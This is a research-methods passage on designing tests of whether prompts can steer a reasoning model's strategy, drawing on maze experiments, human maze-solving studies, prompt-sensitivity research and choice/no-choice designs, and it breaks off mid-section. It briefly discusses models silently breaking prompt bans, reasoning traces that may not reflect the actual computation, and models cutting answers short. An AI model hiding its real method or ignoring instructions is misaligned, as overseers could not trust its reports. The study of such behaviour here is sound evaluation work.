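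The model might notice the change, though. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) asked models whether someone had altered their reasoning. In one case, Kimi noticed an irrelevant sentence about the Amazon rainforest in the middle of a technical problem and still answered correctly. In the maze test, a model that noticed the false wall could check the picture, correct its copy, and search that instead. Its answer would then look like evidence of a visual strategy. The test also works only on models whose reasoning the tester can edit, which rules out models with hidden traces.

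Whether a trace reflects the model's computation matters more for some questions than for others. If a prompt bans written search and the trace contains a search, the model has broken the ban, whether or not the search produced the answer. But if the tester wants to know whether the model could have solved the maze without searching, they need to know what produced the answer.

### Token counts, time and errors

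When a provider hides the reasoning text, a tester can still measure how many tokens a model uses, how long it takes and how often it fails. Changes in the token count from one maze to another can be more informative than a single average.

Suppose a tester makes mazes of the same size with routes of 10, 20 and 30 moves. The numbers here are invented. In the serial search, the model uses 400 tokens to copy the picture and 60 for each move of the route, with a 1% chance of a fatal error at each move. In the method that examines the picture in a fixed number of tokens, the model uses 400 tokens for that and one to write each move, with a 10% chance of misreading the maze whatever the length of the route. It produces 100 tokens a second in both cases.

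| Route length | Serial search: tokens | Serial search: time | Serial search: errors | Fixed cost: tokens | Fixed cost: time | Fixed cost: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 moves | 1,000 | 10 s | 9.6% | 410 | 4.1 s | 10% |
| 20 moves | 1,600 | 16 s | 18.2% | 420 | 4.2 s | 10% |
| 30 moves | 2,200 | 22 s | 26.0% | 430 | 4.3 s | 10% |

The search's error rate is 1 − 0.99ᴸ, where L is the number of moves. At 10 moves the two methods fail about equally often, so a test at that length alone couldn't distinguish them by accuracy. The search uses 60 more tokens for each added move, while the other method uses one more. Time follows the same pattern here only because the model's speed is constant. On a real service, time also depends on how busy the servers are, so token counts are usually the better measure.

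Real searches are less regular, because the number of steps depends on how many cells the model tries as well as the length of the route. A long corridor without forks may need less searching than a short route surrounded by dead ends. A tester could run a search program on each maze, count its steps, and check whether the model's token counts rise and fall with the step counts.

Palod, Stechly and colleagues made this comparison in *Performative Thinking?* (2025), using a small model that they trained from scratch. They trained it on 500,000 mazes on 30 × 30 grids, each with a full record of how A* searched it. A* is a search algorithm that gives priority to cells that seem closer to the goal. The model learned to write similar records and solved 80% of new mazes of the same type.

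The length of the model's records was only loosely related to how much work A* needed, and the relationship disappeared on some types of maze that differed from the training data. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) reports correlations between record length and search effort of 0.197 in one setting and 0.02 in another, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line match. In the first setting, the rank correlation was higher, at 0.509, so harder mazes did tend to have longer records. On 100 grids with no walls, the model produced only five valid routes, and on some of these easy grids it kept writing until it reached its limit of about 32,000 tokens.

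The researchers had trained this model to write out its searches, yet its token counts often didn't show the expected rise with difficulty. A model may therefore still be searching when its token counts don't clearly rise. Large reasoning models have much broader training and may behave differently, but a tester can't assume that their token counts measure useful work.

Solving times in the maze study have similar limits as evidence. GPT-5.5 averaged 28.6 seconds on the core mazes and 91 seconds on the ultra-hard ones, which fits the serial search that Rodríguez Salgado infers. But the ultra-hard mazes have 400 cells, compared with at most 169 in the core groups whose sizes he lists, so the ultra-hard mazes would take longer to copy even if the model then found the route without a step-by-step search.

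The seven ultra-hard mazes that have a route are all the same size, which makes them a fairer comparison. GPT-5.5 took 100 seconds on the maze with the shortest route (28 moves) and 77 seconds on one with a 41-move route, which it wrongly called impossible. Across all seven, the correlation between time and route length is only about 0.3. This is weak evidence against the model having used a search, because there are so few mazes and the token limit cut off two of the replies.

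### Do people need longer for longer paths?

The method in the example that uses a fixed amount of computation is often how people imagine solving a maze by sight. Rodríguez Salgado writes that a person traces even a complex 20 × 20 maze "visually in seconds", and that human-like planning shouldn't need proportionally more computation for the same visual structure. He didn't time anyone, and lists human timing as future work. Psychologists who timed people on simpler tasks of this kind found that longer paths take longer.

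*Size invariance in curve tracing* (Jolicoeur and Ingleton, 1991) describes an experiment that Jolicoeur and two colleagues published in 1986. People saw two winding curves that did not cross, with two Xs, and had to say whether both Xs were on the same curve. The straight-line distance between the Xs was always the same, but people took longer to say that they were on the same curve when they were further apart along it. This suggests that people traced the curve mentally. Eye movements didn't cause the delay, because it also occurred when the picture appeared for only a quarter of a second.

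When Jolicoeur and Ingleton doubled the size of the whole picture, response times changed little or not at all. This suggests that people trace faster when the curves are larger and further apart.

*Mental maze solving* (Crowe et al., 2000) found much the same with mazes. Thirteen people looked at mazes in which a single path without forks either led to one of several exits or stopped inside. They pressed a key to give the number of the exit, or zero if there was none. Response times rose with the length of the path and the number of turns, even though there were no wrong routes to try. In a separate experiment with ten people, turns added time even when the length stayed the same. The researchers also recorded three people's eyes, which moved along the path in order and stopped more often on longer paths.

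Forks appear to add more time. In *The Neural Representation of Prospective Choice during Spatial Planning and Decisions* (2017), 29 people took an average of 545 milliseconds to respond in mazes with two choice points and 440 milliseconds in mazes with one. In *Effects of maze appearance on maze solving* (2025), Semizer, Yu and colleagues point out that a person solving a branching maze has to explore more paths and remember which ones failed. This is also serial search, although the person does it by eye.

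Crowe, Averbeck and colleagues (2005), in *Dynamics of Parietal Neural Activity during Spatial Cognitive Processing*, looked for such a process in the brains of two monkeys as they solved mazes without moving their eyes. When a path turned a corner, the direction represented by a group of neurons gradually shifted towards the turn, although the picture hadn't changed. This would be expected if the monkeys followed the path bit by bit. But later, neurons representing the near and far parts of the path were active together, so the process was not purely serial.

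These findings show that the time a person takes to solve a maze by sight is not fixed. They don't show how long a person would need for a 20 × 20 maze with traps, and most of the tasks called for a key press instead of a list of moves. Seconds and tokens also aren't comparable units. But if a model uses more tokens on longer paths, that alone doesn't show that it works differently from a person. The model could be searching a grid, or following a corridor and describing it as it goes.

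Adding turns to an unbranched path while keeping its length the same might distinguish these two explanations. Extra turns slow people down, but they shouldn't slow a search that spends the same effort on each cell. The test would fail if the model wrote its moves as "right five, down three", because each turn would then add words to a grid search too.

The tester could also change how a maze looks without changing its layout. Semizer and colleagues found that 24 people took 1.00 seconds on 5 × 5 mazes with thick paths and 0.82 seconds on those with thin paths. In a second experiment, wavy walls slowed people down. Once a model has copied the maze correctly, the thickness of the paths shouldn't affect a search of the copy. It could still affect the copying, so the tester would also have to measure how accurately the model reads each version.

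The table sets out what a tester can infer from each kind of evidence.

| Evidence | What it supports | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A correct answer | The model had a method that worked, or guessed | Which method it used |
| A search in the full trace | The model broke a ban on written search | Whether the search produced the answer |
| No search in the full trace | The model obeyed a ban on written search | Whether it searched internally |
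| A summary or polished solution that describes a search | The model probably searched | How much it searched |
| A summary or polished solution that describes no search | Very little | Whether the text leaves out failed attempts |
| The model's later account of its method | How the model explains its answer | What it actually did |
| An answer that changes when the tester edits the trace | The model used the edited text | Whether it relies on its own text to the same extent |
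| Tracing of the model's internal computation | Some of the steps that produced one answer | Whether it uses the same steps on other problems |
| Token counts that rise with route length in mazes of equal size | The model writes more for longer routes | Whether it searches a grid or follows the path in words |
| Token counts that stay nearly flat as routes get longer | A full written search is less likely | Whether unrelated text hides the rise, or the model searches internally |

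## How can the wording of a prompt distort a measure of ability?

Even when a tester knows which strategy a model used, the score may depend partly on the prompt. GPT-5.4 solved 19 of 20 mazes with the standard prompt and 17 with the visual one. Before attributing a gap like this to a ban on a strategy, a tester needs to know how much scores change when the prompt is altered in ways unrelated to strategy.

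### Small changes in wording

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the format of their prompts, such as the spacing, the capitalization and the punctuation after a label like "Passage:". They tried ten formats on each of 53 tasks and measured the gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats. The median gap was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B, a small open model.

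The format could also change which model looked better. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points with one format, switching to another format put the other model ahead by at least two points about 14% of the time. An arbitrary choice of format can therefore change both a model's score and its rank against other models.

Those models are now old, and some of the instability may have come from the scoring. Sclar and colleagues mostly counted an answer as right if the model gave it a higher probability than the other permitted answers, even if the model would have written something else. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared rigid scoring of this kind with a judge model that checked whether each written answer meant the same as the correct one. They tested seven models on six sets of questions, with 12 versions of each prompt.

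On one set of multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25%, about what guessing would give, to 90% under rigid scoring. With the judge, its accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of only half a point. The rigid method had lowered the score by failing to recognise right answers. A sufficiently flexible program can avoid this problem. On mathematics problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's.

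An average score can stay stable across prompts while individual answers change. Hua and colleagues had people mark a sample of Gemma-2's answers to GPQA, a test of hard science questions. The model was either right with all 12 prompts or wrong with all 12 on only 52% of the questions. The researchers had turned off the model's random choice of words, so most of these changes probably came from the prompts.

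*Measured or Real?* (2026) reports a similar result for 15 models on 2,365 easy science questions. It tested them with 32 prompt configurations that varied the wording, the order of the options and the number of worked examples. It also calculated how reliably a single configuration shows which questions are hard for a model, on a scale where 1 is perfect. This reliability was no higher than 0.65 for any model. Averaging over all 32 configurations raised it to at least 0.85 for every model that did better than chance. If a harmless rewording can change which problems a model solves, two prompts tried on only 20 mazes could easily differ by a maze or two for that reason alone.

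The wording of a judge model's prompt may also affect its verdicts. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) asked two models to choose the better of two responses, using two versions of the judging prompt. The rewording changed the usual verdict on two of ten questions for one judge and three of ten for the other. The test was very small, and the second prompt also added step-by-step instructions. Choosing the better response is less clear-cut than checking an answer against a key, but deciding whether a trace contains "search" requires similar judgment, so the wording of the rubric could affect measured compliance.

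### A visual puzzle that rewording didn't solve

*Hyperphantasia* (Sepehri, Tinaz et al., 2025) tested whether better wording could help models with a visual task. The model sees a triangle with part of one edge missing and has to choose which of four points the edge leads to, so guessing is right 25% of the time. In the easy version, 90% of the edge is visible, and people get every puzzle right.

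The researchers tried their original prompt and four alternatives. One was much shorter, one told the model to take care, one asked for a single letter with no explanation, and one described the model as an expert with "deep visual thinking capabilities". The table shows the percentage of 100 puzzles that each model solved.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Llama 3.2 11B | Llama 3.2 90B | LLaVA-OneVision 7B | LLaVA-OneVision 72B | Average |
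|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27 | 40 | 36 | 30 | 26 | 42 | 33.5 |
| Short | 32 | 38 | 43 | 28 | 40 | 43 | 37.3 |
| Take care | 26 | 35 | 39 | 32 | 32 | 26 | 31.7 |
| Letter only | 23 | 35 | 27 | 21 | 41 | 39 | 31.0 |
| Visual expert | 25 | 27 | 41 | 27 | 24 | 34 | 29.7 |

Sepehri and colleagues conclude that the prompt's wording had little effect and can't fix the underlying problem. The second claim is well supported, since no prompt brought any model above 43%. The visual-expert prompt, which comes closest to prescribing a visual strategy, had the lowest average.

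"Little effect" is less accurate for individual models, because both LLaVA models' scores varied by 17 points. Some of that variation is probably chance. If a model had a one-in-three chance of solving each puzzle whatever the prompt, and its answers to the five prompts were independent, its best and worst scores would still differ by about 11 points on average. The average difference in the table is about 14 points.

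The test also can't show that wording is harmless on tasks that models do well. These models were already close to guessing, so a bad prompt couldn't have lowered their scores much.

### The same maze in two formats

The way a prompt presents a problem can matter much more than its phrasing. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, gave four models the same mazes in two text formats. One, an adjacency list, names every pair of connected cells, for example by stating that (0,0) connects to (0,1). The other, which the researchers call a visual grid, sets out the maze in rows of text characters, with a dot for an open cell and # for a wall.

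When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 86% of 5 × 5 mazes presented as lists and 34% of those presented as grids. On 7 × 7 mazes, it solved 80% with lists and 16% with grids. The researchers conclude that models rely on methods tied to the input format and lack a general understanding of space. But the scores for 5 × 5 mazes show that the result depended heavily on the rest of the prompt.

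| Model | List, step by step | Grid, step by step | List, no such request | Grid, no such request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 34% | 8% | 34% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78% | 26% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 74% | 30% | 14% | 16% |
| GPT-5-mini | 30% | 32% | 32% | 32% |

A tester who used only the plain prompt would have concluded that Gemini handles grids better than lists, but adding the request for step-by-step reasoning would have reversed that conclusion.

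The marking method probably lowered some of these scores. The mazes contain loops and several workable routes, but Li and colleagues accepted only a route that matched the stored one exactly. GPT-5-mini solved about 30% of the 5 × 5 mazes by this measure. Yet in another part of the study, it correctly answered all 200 true-or-false questions about distances along the paths of 5 × 5 mazes given as lists, so it could presumably find a route. With the plain prompt, Claude scored 0% on 5 × 5 mazes given as lists, 28% on 6 × 6 mazes and 0% on every larger size. Difficulty can't explain that pattern, so some of the zeros may come from answers in a form that the marking program rejected.

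The direction of the bias depends on what the tester wants to measure. A list makes a model look better at understanding a layout than it is, because the list already shows which cells connect. A grid can make a model look worse at planning than it is, because the model has to work out the connections before it can plan. Rodríguez Salgado's comparison of pictures with text has the same problem, since each format requires different work before the search can start.

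### What the prompt asks the model to write

A model may also know how to solve a problem but fail to write the answer in the required form. This possibility was central to a dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025). The models tested are now outdated, but the arguments still apply to tests of reasoning.

One of the study's puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The researchers asked models for the complete list of moves and checked it with a program. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disc puzzle almost every time, but its accuracy was close to zero with eight or more discs. As puzzles approached the size at which models failed, the models began to write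 less reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a fundamental limit.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) objected that the test confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out a long list of moves. Lawsen estimated that each move takes about ten tokens. The models could write at most 64,000 tokens, and the list doubles with every added disc.

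| Discs | Moves | Approximate tokens for the list |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

A model with this limit can't list the solution for 13 discs or more, however good it is at solving the puzzle. But most of the models failed with fewer than nine discs, where the list would still have fitted easily. Lawsen acknowledges this in the revised comment and argues that the models stopped early to avoid a very long reply. In one example from a replication, a model wrote that the pattern continues and that it would stop there.

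Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that prints the moves for 15 discs. The models wrote it with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for a reliable estimate. This shows that changing the required output can greatly change the score. The program is a standard exercise that the models may have remembered from training, so the result doesn't show that they could carry out the moves themselves.

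Shojaee and colleagues report that giving models the algorithm didn't help either. This suggests that finding the method was not the obstacle, but it doesn't settle the dispute, since a model that stops because the list is too long would stop with or without the algorithm. The positions of the errors are better evidence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 discs, although it got past move 100 with ten. The length limit or a decision to leave the list unfinished can't easily explain a wrong move that early.

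Lawsen's objection to another puzzle, River Crossing, is stronger. Pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, there is no solution, but the study counted every attempt as a failure, even if a model correctly said the puzzle was unsolvable. This biased the scores downwards. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which re-examined both puzzles, also found that the original test included unsolvable cases. These cases don't explain all the failures, however, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

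Lawsen also found that the prompt for a puzzle about rearranging blocks asked for the shortest sequence of moves, but the checking program accepted any valid sequence. Finding the shortest sequence can be much harder, so a model that followed the prompt might work on a problem that the test didn't require it to solve.

The longest route in MazeBench takes only 42 moves, so the length of the answer is not an obstacle, although a model's working can still reach the token limit on the largest mazes. The more relevant lesson from the dispute is that the required output determines whether a test measures knowledge of a method or the ability to carry it out without a mistake.

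### Right once or right every time

A single try can make a model look more reliable than it is. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture are not steaming. The questions come in families of four. Each family has one original question and three variants that change the wording, the objects or the layout, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

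The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all the models' wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

A model with a 97% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, would get four in a row right only 89% of the time, even if the wording had no effect. So the lower figure doesn't mean that rewording confused the models about 11% of the time. Some variants also change the picture, which can make a question harder. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries, so the scores are probably lower than they would be on ordinary easy questions.

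Repeated runs can also reveal differences between models that are not clear from a single score. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 problems of one type in each of three runs, while GPT-6 Sol solved only 16 of them every time. On the first run, the margins of error around their scores overlapped. Similarly, a model that solves a maze once when a prompt forbids a strategy may fail the same maze on the next try.

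### How a ban can lower a score by itself

All these distortions can occur when a prompt forbids a strategy, because the ban changes the prompt's wording and often what the model is allowed to write. A ban can also lower a score in ways that other prompt changes don't, even if the model still uses the forbidden strategy.

A prompt that forbids a strategy may also stop the model from writing down working it needs. Suppose a ban on text grids makes a model stop writing down the maze, but the model still tries one route after another, now keeping track of the walls without notes. If, to pick made-up numbers, its chance of a mistake at each move rises from 1% to 3%, its success rate on 20-move routes falls from 82% to 54%. A tester who saw only the scores might conclude that the model had switched to a weak visual strategy, even though it was still searching route by route.

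The letter-only prompt in Hyperphantasia is a mild ban on written working. Five of the six models scored 3 to 9 points lower with it than with the original prompt, while LLaVA-OneVision 7B scored 15 points higher. Each score is based on 100 puzzles, so the smaller drops could easily be due to chance. Telling models to answer without reasoning had much larger effects on mathematics problems, where GPT-5.4 lost more than 20 points.

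A ban may also distract the model by giving it something else to check at every step, and any text about whether a step is allowed uses tokens that could have gone towards the problem. The best evidence comes from Fu and colleagues, who found that repeating rules about format just before Qwen3-32B wrote its reply made it follow them more often but solve fewer problems. The rules didn't concern the method, and the model had already finished its reasoning, so a change of strategy probably doesn't explain the drop. A ban on a strategy could plausibly reduce performance more, because the model has to apply it throughout its reasoning.

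Finally, a ban may conflict with the answer format. The visual-intuition prompt, for example, forbids rows and columns but requires an exact list of moves. A model that avoids anything resembling a grid might write "two right, one down" instead of one word for each move, and a rigid scoring program could mark the answer wrong even if the route is correct.

When a tester changes an instruction and the answer format at once, their effects are hard to separate. The warning in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* changed both the instruction and the field in which the model reported whether it had solved the problem, so the study had to test the two changes separately on five of its models.

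Other instructions in a prompt that bans a strategy can also raise a score. Han and colleagues' prompt against brute force also told models to justify every step. With this prompt, DeepSeek-R1 solved slightly more of the mathematics brainteasers but used brute force almost as often as before. If the gain was not due to chance, the instruction to justify every step may explain it better than a change of strategy does. A score can therefore stay the same because a gain from the rest of the prompt offsets a loss from the ban.

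## How should a test of prompt steering be designed?

A test of prompt steering has to measure which strategy the model uses separately from how well that strategy works. Psychologists studying arithmetic faced the same problem with people, and in the 1990s they developed a method that testers can partly reuse.

### Letting people choose, then taking the choice away

Comparing the success rates of strategies that people choose for themselves can be misleading, as Hickendorff, Van Putten and colleagues (2010) explain in *Individual differences in strategy use on division problems*. A strategy's success rate may be high because better students prefer it, or low because people reserve it for hard problems.

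In their own study, 362 Dutch pupils could solve division problems in their heads or on paper. On a hard problem, 864 ÷ 36, they got 57% of the mental answers and 79% of the written ones right. On an easy one, 663 ÷ 3, they got 95% and 90% right. Pooling the two problems makes mental calculation look better overall, by 89% to 82%, mainly because most of the mental answers came from the easy problem.

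*Older and Younger Adults' Strategy Choices in Multiplication* (Siegler and Lemaire, 1997) introduced the choice/no-choice method to avoid this bias. In the choice condition, people pick their own strategy for each problem. In each no-choice condition, they must use one assigned strategy for every problem, so that strategy's success rate no longer depends on who chose it or when. Siegler and Lemaire tested 20-year-olds and 70-year-olds on multiplication by mental arithmetic, pencil and paper, or calculator. How often people chose a strategy for a problem depended mostly on how fast and accurate the strategy was, and people did better with a choice than without one.

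Hickendorff and colleagues used part of this method. Pupils first worked freely, then got similar problems and had to write down their working. The teacher warned them that an answer without working would count as wrong, and only 26 of 1,428 answers had none. Pupils who had solved a problem mentally did better on its written counterpart, a gain equivalent to going from a 50% to a 66% chance of success. Pupils who had already used paper did about as well as before, as we would expect if the gain came from the change of strategy.

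About ten years after the method appeared, *Strengths and Weaknesses of the Choice/No-Choice Method in Research on Strategy Use* reviewed the studies that had used it. *Children's Strategy Choices on Complex Subtraction Problems* (Caviola, Mammarella and colleagues, 2018) describes the criticism that an experimenter can impose only a few strategies, and a person's best one may not be among them.

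### What carries over to models

For a model, the default prompt serves as the choice condition, and a prescription prompt is the closest equivalent to a no-choice condition. Hickendorff and colleagues had to write two versions of each problem and always put the choice condition first, because pupils remember what they have just done. A model normally starts a new conversation with no memory of the last one, so a tester can use identical problems in every condition. Mixing the order of the runs is still sensible, in case the provider updates the model partway through.

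Enforcing the strategy is harder, because a tester who uses only a prompt has to rely on the model to follow the instruction, whereas an experimenter can take away a calculator. The pupils wrote down their working in 98% of their answers, but Phi-4 used chain construction in only 61% of its answers when the Paris team's prompt named it. Phi-4's accuracy with that prompt therefore reflects a mixture of strategies.

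Siegler and Lemaire's result also suggests caution in interpreting a lower score when a prompt prescribes a strategy. The strategy may work well on some problems, and the model may have lost accuracy because it could no longer choose another one for the rest. On the knights-and-knaves puzzles, though, naming a strategy hardly changed Phi-4's accuracy. *Reasoning Strategies in Large Language Models* takes this as a sign that the model can't pick the best strategy by itself.

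### Six versions of the prompt

The maze experiment compared a standard prompt with one that combined bans and a prescription. A tester needs at least six conditions to separate the effects of the bans from those of the prescription. The wordings here are examples.

| Condition | Text added to the standard maze request |
|---|---|
| Default | None |
| Neutral | Instructions unrelated to method, such as how to lay out the reply |
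| Ban | "Do not copy the maze into rows and columns or test routes one at a time." |
| Prescription | "Look at the picture and follow the open path to the goal." |
| Ban and prescription | Both of these instructions |
| Ban with a way out | The ban, then "If you cannot solve the maze without doing this, say so and stop." |

The required answer format should be the same in all six conditions, and the scoring program should accept any valid method. The added text should also be the same length in every condition except the default. The tester can pad the shorter versions with neutral sentences.

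The neutral prompt is necessary because any change to a prompt can change a model's answers. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam questions. The model changed 14.9% of its answers when they changed the patient's gender and 14.1% when they only paraphrased a sentence, so the first figure doesn't by itself show that the model is sensitive to gender.

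The size of a prompt change also affects how often the answer changes. In a test of medical advice, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer about home care in 6% of cases when a paraphrase altered 5% of the tokens, and in 14% when it altered 60%. Rerunning the original prompt is not an adequate substitute for a neutral prompt. Yang and colleagues examined 24 combinations of edit, question and model. In 14 of them, the edit had a larger effect than rerunning the same prompt, but in 12 of those 14, the effect was not distinguishable from that of a paraphrase of matching size.

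Researchers have written neutral prompts in different ways. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) replaced advice about data science with advice about arranging office supplies, keeping the length within 1% of the original. This controls well for length, but the irrelevant text might distract the model. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) instead used a longer version of the ordinary task instructions, with no advice on strategy, and five paraphrases of it. This approach seems better for mazes, since the model reads only text about the task.

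The test should also use several wordings of each steering prompt. *PILAPS* (2026) tested eight models on understanding implied meaning in English and Chinese, and found that accuracy depended more on the wording when the prompt asked for a way of reasoning than when it simply asked the question. If only one of five wordings of a ban changes the model's method, the tester has learned little beyond the effect of that wording.

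Giving the model the option to report that it can't comply helps to explain silent violations. If a model searches silently under the ban alone but reports that it can't comply when given the option, it may have searched before only because it had to give an answer. But the option might also encourage the model to give up on mazes it could solve. Adding a similar option to the neutral prompt would show how often it gives up without a ban.

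Another version would test how the replies are labelled. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) told a model to use words such as "First" and "Therefore" without doing any intermediate reasoning. A maze test could similarly ask for visual language, such as "I can see that the path bends left", without specifying a method. If the person or model labelling the replies then counts more of them as visual, the labels may partly measure vocabulary.

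### A task on which the model can switch

If the model searches as often under the ban as under the neutral prompt, it may lack a visual strategy, or it may be bad at obeying bans on any strategy. A positive control, a test in which the tester expects an effect, helps separate these explanations. Yang and colleagues used one to check that their method could detect a real effect. They swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male, and the two models changed their answers 87% and 96% of the time.

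For a ban on search, the control should be a task on which the model can use another strategy. Knights-and-knaves puzzles would suit Phi-4, which can solve at least some of them by chain construction. The tester could forbid the model from assuming that a character is a knight or a knave and then testing the consequences. If a model obeys that ban but not the one on maze search, the obstacle probably involves mazes or pictures. If it ignores both, its behaviour on the mazes is little evidence about its visual abilities.

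A control that uses mazes would be closer to the real test. GPT-5.4 solved all eight empty or nearly empty mazes with reasoning off, so it didn't need a long written search for those. With reasoning on, an effective ban should reduce the number of tokens the model uses on these mazes, unless it already uses very few. If the count stays high, the ban probably isn't changing the model's method, even on mazes it can solve another way.

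A tester with an open model could also train it to solve mazes both by written search and by writing only the route. Du and colleagues trained separate copies of a model on different formats, but training a single model on both would ensure that it had two methods available. The tester could then check whether a prompt can switch the model from one method to the other.

### Measuring the change in strategy and its effect

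Let S be the share of runs that use the strategy of interest, and A the share with the right answer. For a ban, S can be the share of runs that avoid the forbidden strategy. The tester then calculates three quantities:

change in strategy use: ΔS = S(steering prompt) − S(neutral prompt)

change in accuracy: ΔA = A(steering prompt) − A(neutral prompt)

estimated effect of the strategy = ΔA / ΔS

The change in strategy use is a manipulation check, a measurement of whether an experimental instruction changed what it was meant to change. If strategy use barely changes, the prompt didn't steer the model, and the change in accuracy can't be used to judge how well the other strategy works.

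The ratio estimates how much accuracy changes in the runs that switch strategy because of the prompt. If a prompt makes half of the runs switch and raises overall accuracy by 2 points, those runs gained 4 points on average, provided the prompt didn't affect the others.

That condition is the main weakness of the estimate. Economists use the same calculation and call whatever causes the switch an instrument. *IV Co-Scientist* (2026) explains that an instrument must affect the outcome only through the treatment. Here the prompt is the instrument and the strategy is the treatment, so the prompt must affect accuracy only by changing the strategy. The usual interpretation also requires that the prompt doesn't push any runs away from the strategy it names.

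The Paris team's results for Phi-4 illustrate the ratio. The team didn't use a neutral prompt, so this table compares each strategy prompt with the prompt that named no strategy.

| Strategy named | Change in use (points) | Change in accuracy (points) | Estimated effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain construction | +49 | +1.8 | +3.7 |
| Supposition following | +11 | −2.1 | −19.1 |
| Compound | +69 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
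| Concatenation | +38 | +0.2 | +0.5 |

For chain construction, 1.8 / 0.49 gives a gain of about 4 points. For supposition following, −2.1 / 0.11 gives a loss of about 19 points, although accuracy changed by about the same amount in both cases. Phi-4 already used supposition following in 88% of its answers, so the prompt could hardly increase its use, and dividing by such a small increase produces a large number.

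It also magnifies any error. With 2,400 puzzles per prompt, the 95% margin of error on each change in accuracy is about 2.8 points if we treat the runs as separate samples. That error alone gives a range of −2 to +9 points for the effect of chain construction and −45 to +7 for supposition following. The change in use is also uncertain, because the team labelled only 100 answers per prompt. For supposition following, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 18 points, so even if accuracy fell by exactly 2.1 points, the estimated loss would range from about 12 to about 49 points.

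These prompts may also have affected accuracy in ways other than by changing the model's strategy, because they gave numbered steps and were longer than the prompt that named no strategy. If the extra text lowered accuracy by 2 points whatever strategy the model used, correcting for that would double the estimate for chain construction to about 8 points and shrink the one for supposition following from −19 to about −1.

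Labeling errors can also change the estimated gain. If chain construction really increased by 25 points instead of 49, the estimated gain would be 7 points instead of 4.

Broad categories are easier to label reliably. In the division study, two experts almost always agreed on whether a pupil had used a written method (kappa was 0.95), but agreed less often on which written method it was (0.76). Someone testing a model on mazes might therefore start by labeling only whether the model searched.

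When a provider hides the trace, the tester can't calculate the ratio. For example, GPT-5.4's score fell by 10 points with the visual prompt. The estimated effect would be −10 points if that prompt had changed the strategy in every run, but −40 if it had done so in only a quarter of them.

### The trouble with scoring only the runs that obeyed

Discarding the runs that broke the ban leaves a non-random sample to score, because the ban may be easier to obey on easy problems.

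Suppose a test has 50 easy mazes and 50 hard ones, and a model solves 90% of the easy mazes and 30% of the hard ones whichever strategy it uses. Its overall accuracy is 60%. When the prompt bans a strategy, the model obeys on 40 easy mazes and 10 hard ones, and solves 36 of those easy mazes and 3 of those hard ones. Its accuracy on the mazes where it obeyed is 39 out of 50, or 78%. The ban seems to have raised accuracy by 18 points, although the change of strategy had no effect.

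Comparing each of those runs with a neutral-prompt run on the same maze would remove the bias in this example, but not every bias. A model might try to follow the path by eye, get stuck, and then go back to searching. The tester would label that run as a violation and discard it. If this happened every time the visual method failed, the remaining runs would all be successes, and a method that works half the time would seem to work perfectly.

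Hickendorff and colleagues also excluded the answers that broke the rule, but these were fewer than 2% of the total and could hardly have affected the result. Doing the same with Phi-4 and chain construction would remove 39% of the answers.

It is sounder to score every run under the prompt it was given, whether or not the model obeyed. Medical researchers do the same when some patients don't take their assigned drug, and call it intention-to-treat analysis. This measures the effect of the prompt. If the required assumptions are reasonable, the tester can then divide that effect by the change in strategy use to estimate the effect of the strategy itself.

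If a study reports only selected runs, readers can sometimes calculate how much the selection could have changed the result. Jang and colleagues found that turning on thinking cut Qwen3-235B's accuracy on modified puzzles from 74% to 38%, after excluding runs in which the model misunderstood the puzzle. They excluded 14% of runs with thinking off and 3% with it on. Even if every excluded run was wrong with thinking off and right with it on, accuracy would still fall from 64% to 40%, so the selection can't explain the whole difference.

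### How many problems are enough?

The number of problems depends on the smallest change the tester wants to detect. Suppose the model solves 95% of mazes with the neutral prompt, and the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 85% at the usual 5% significance level. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a standard formula for this:

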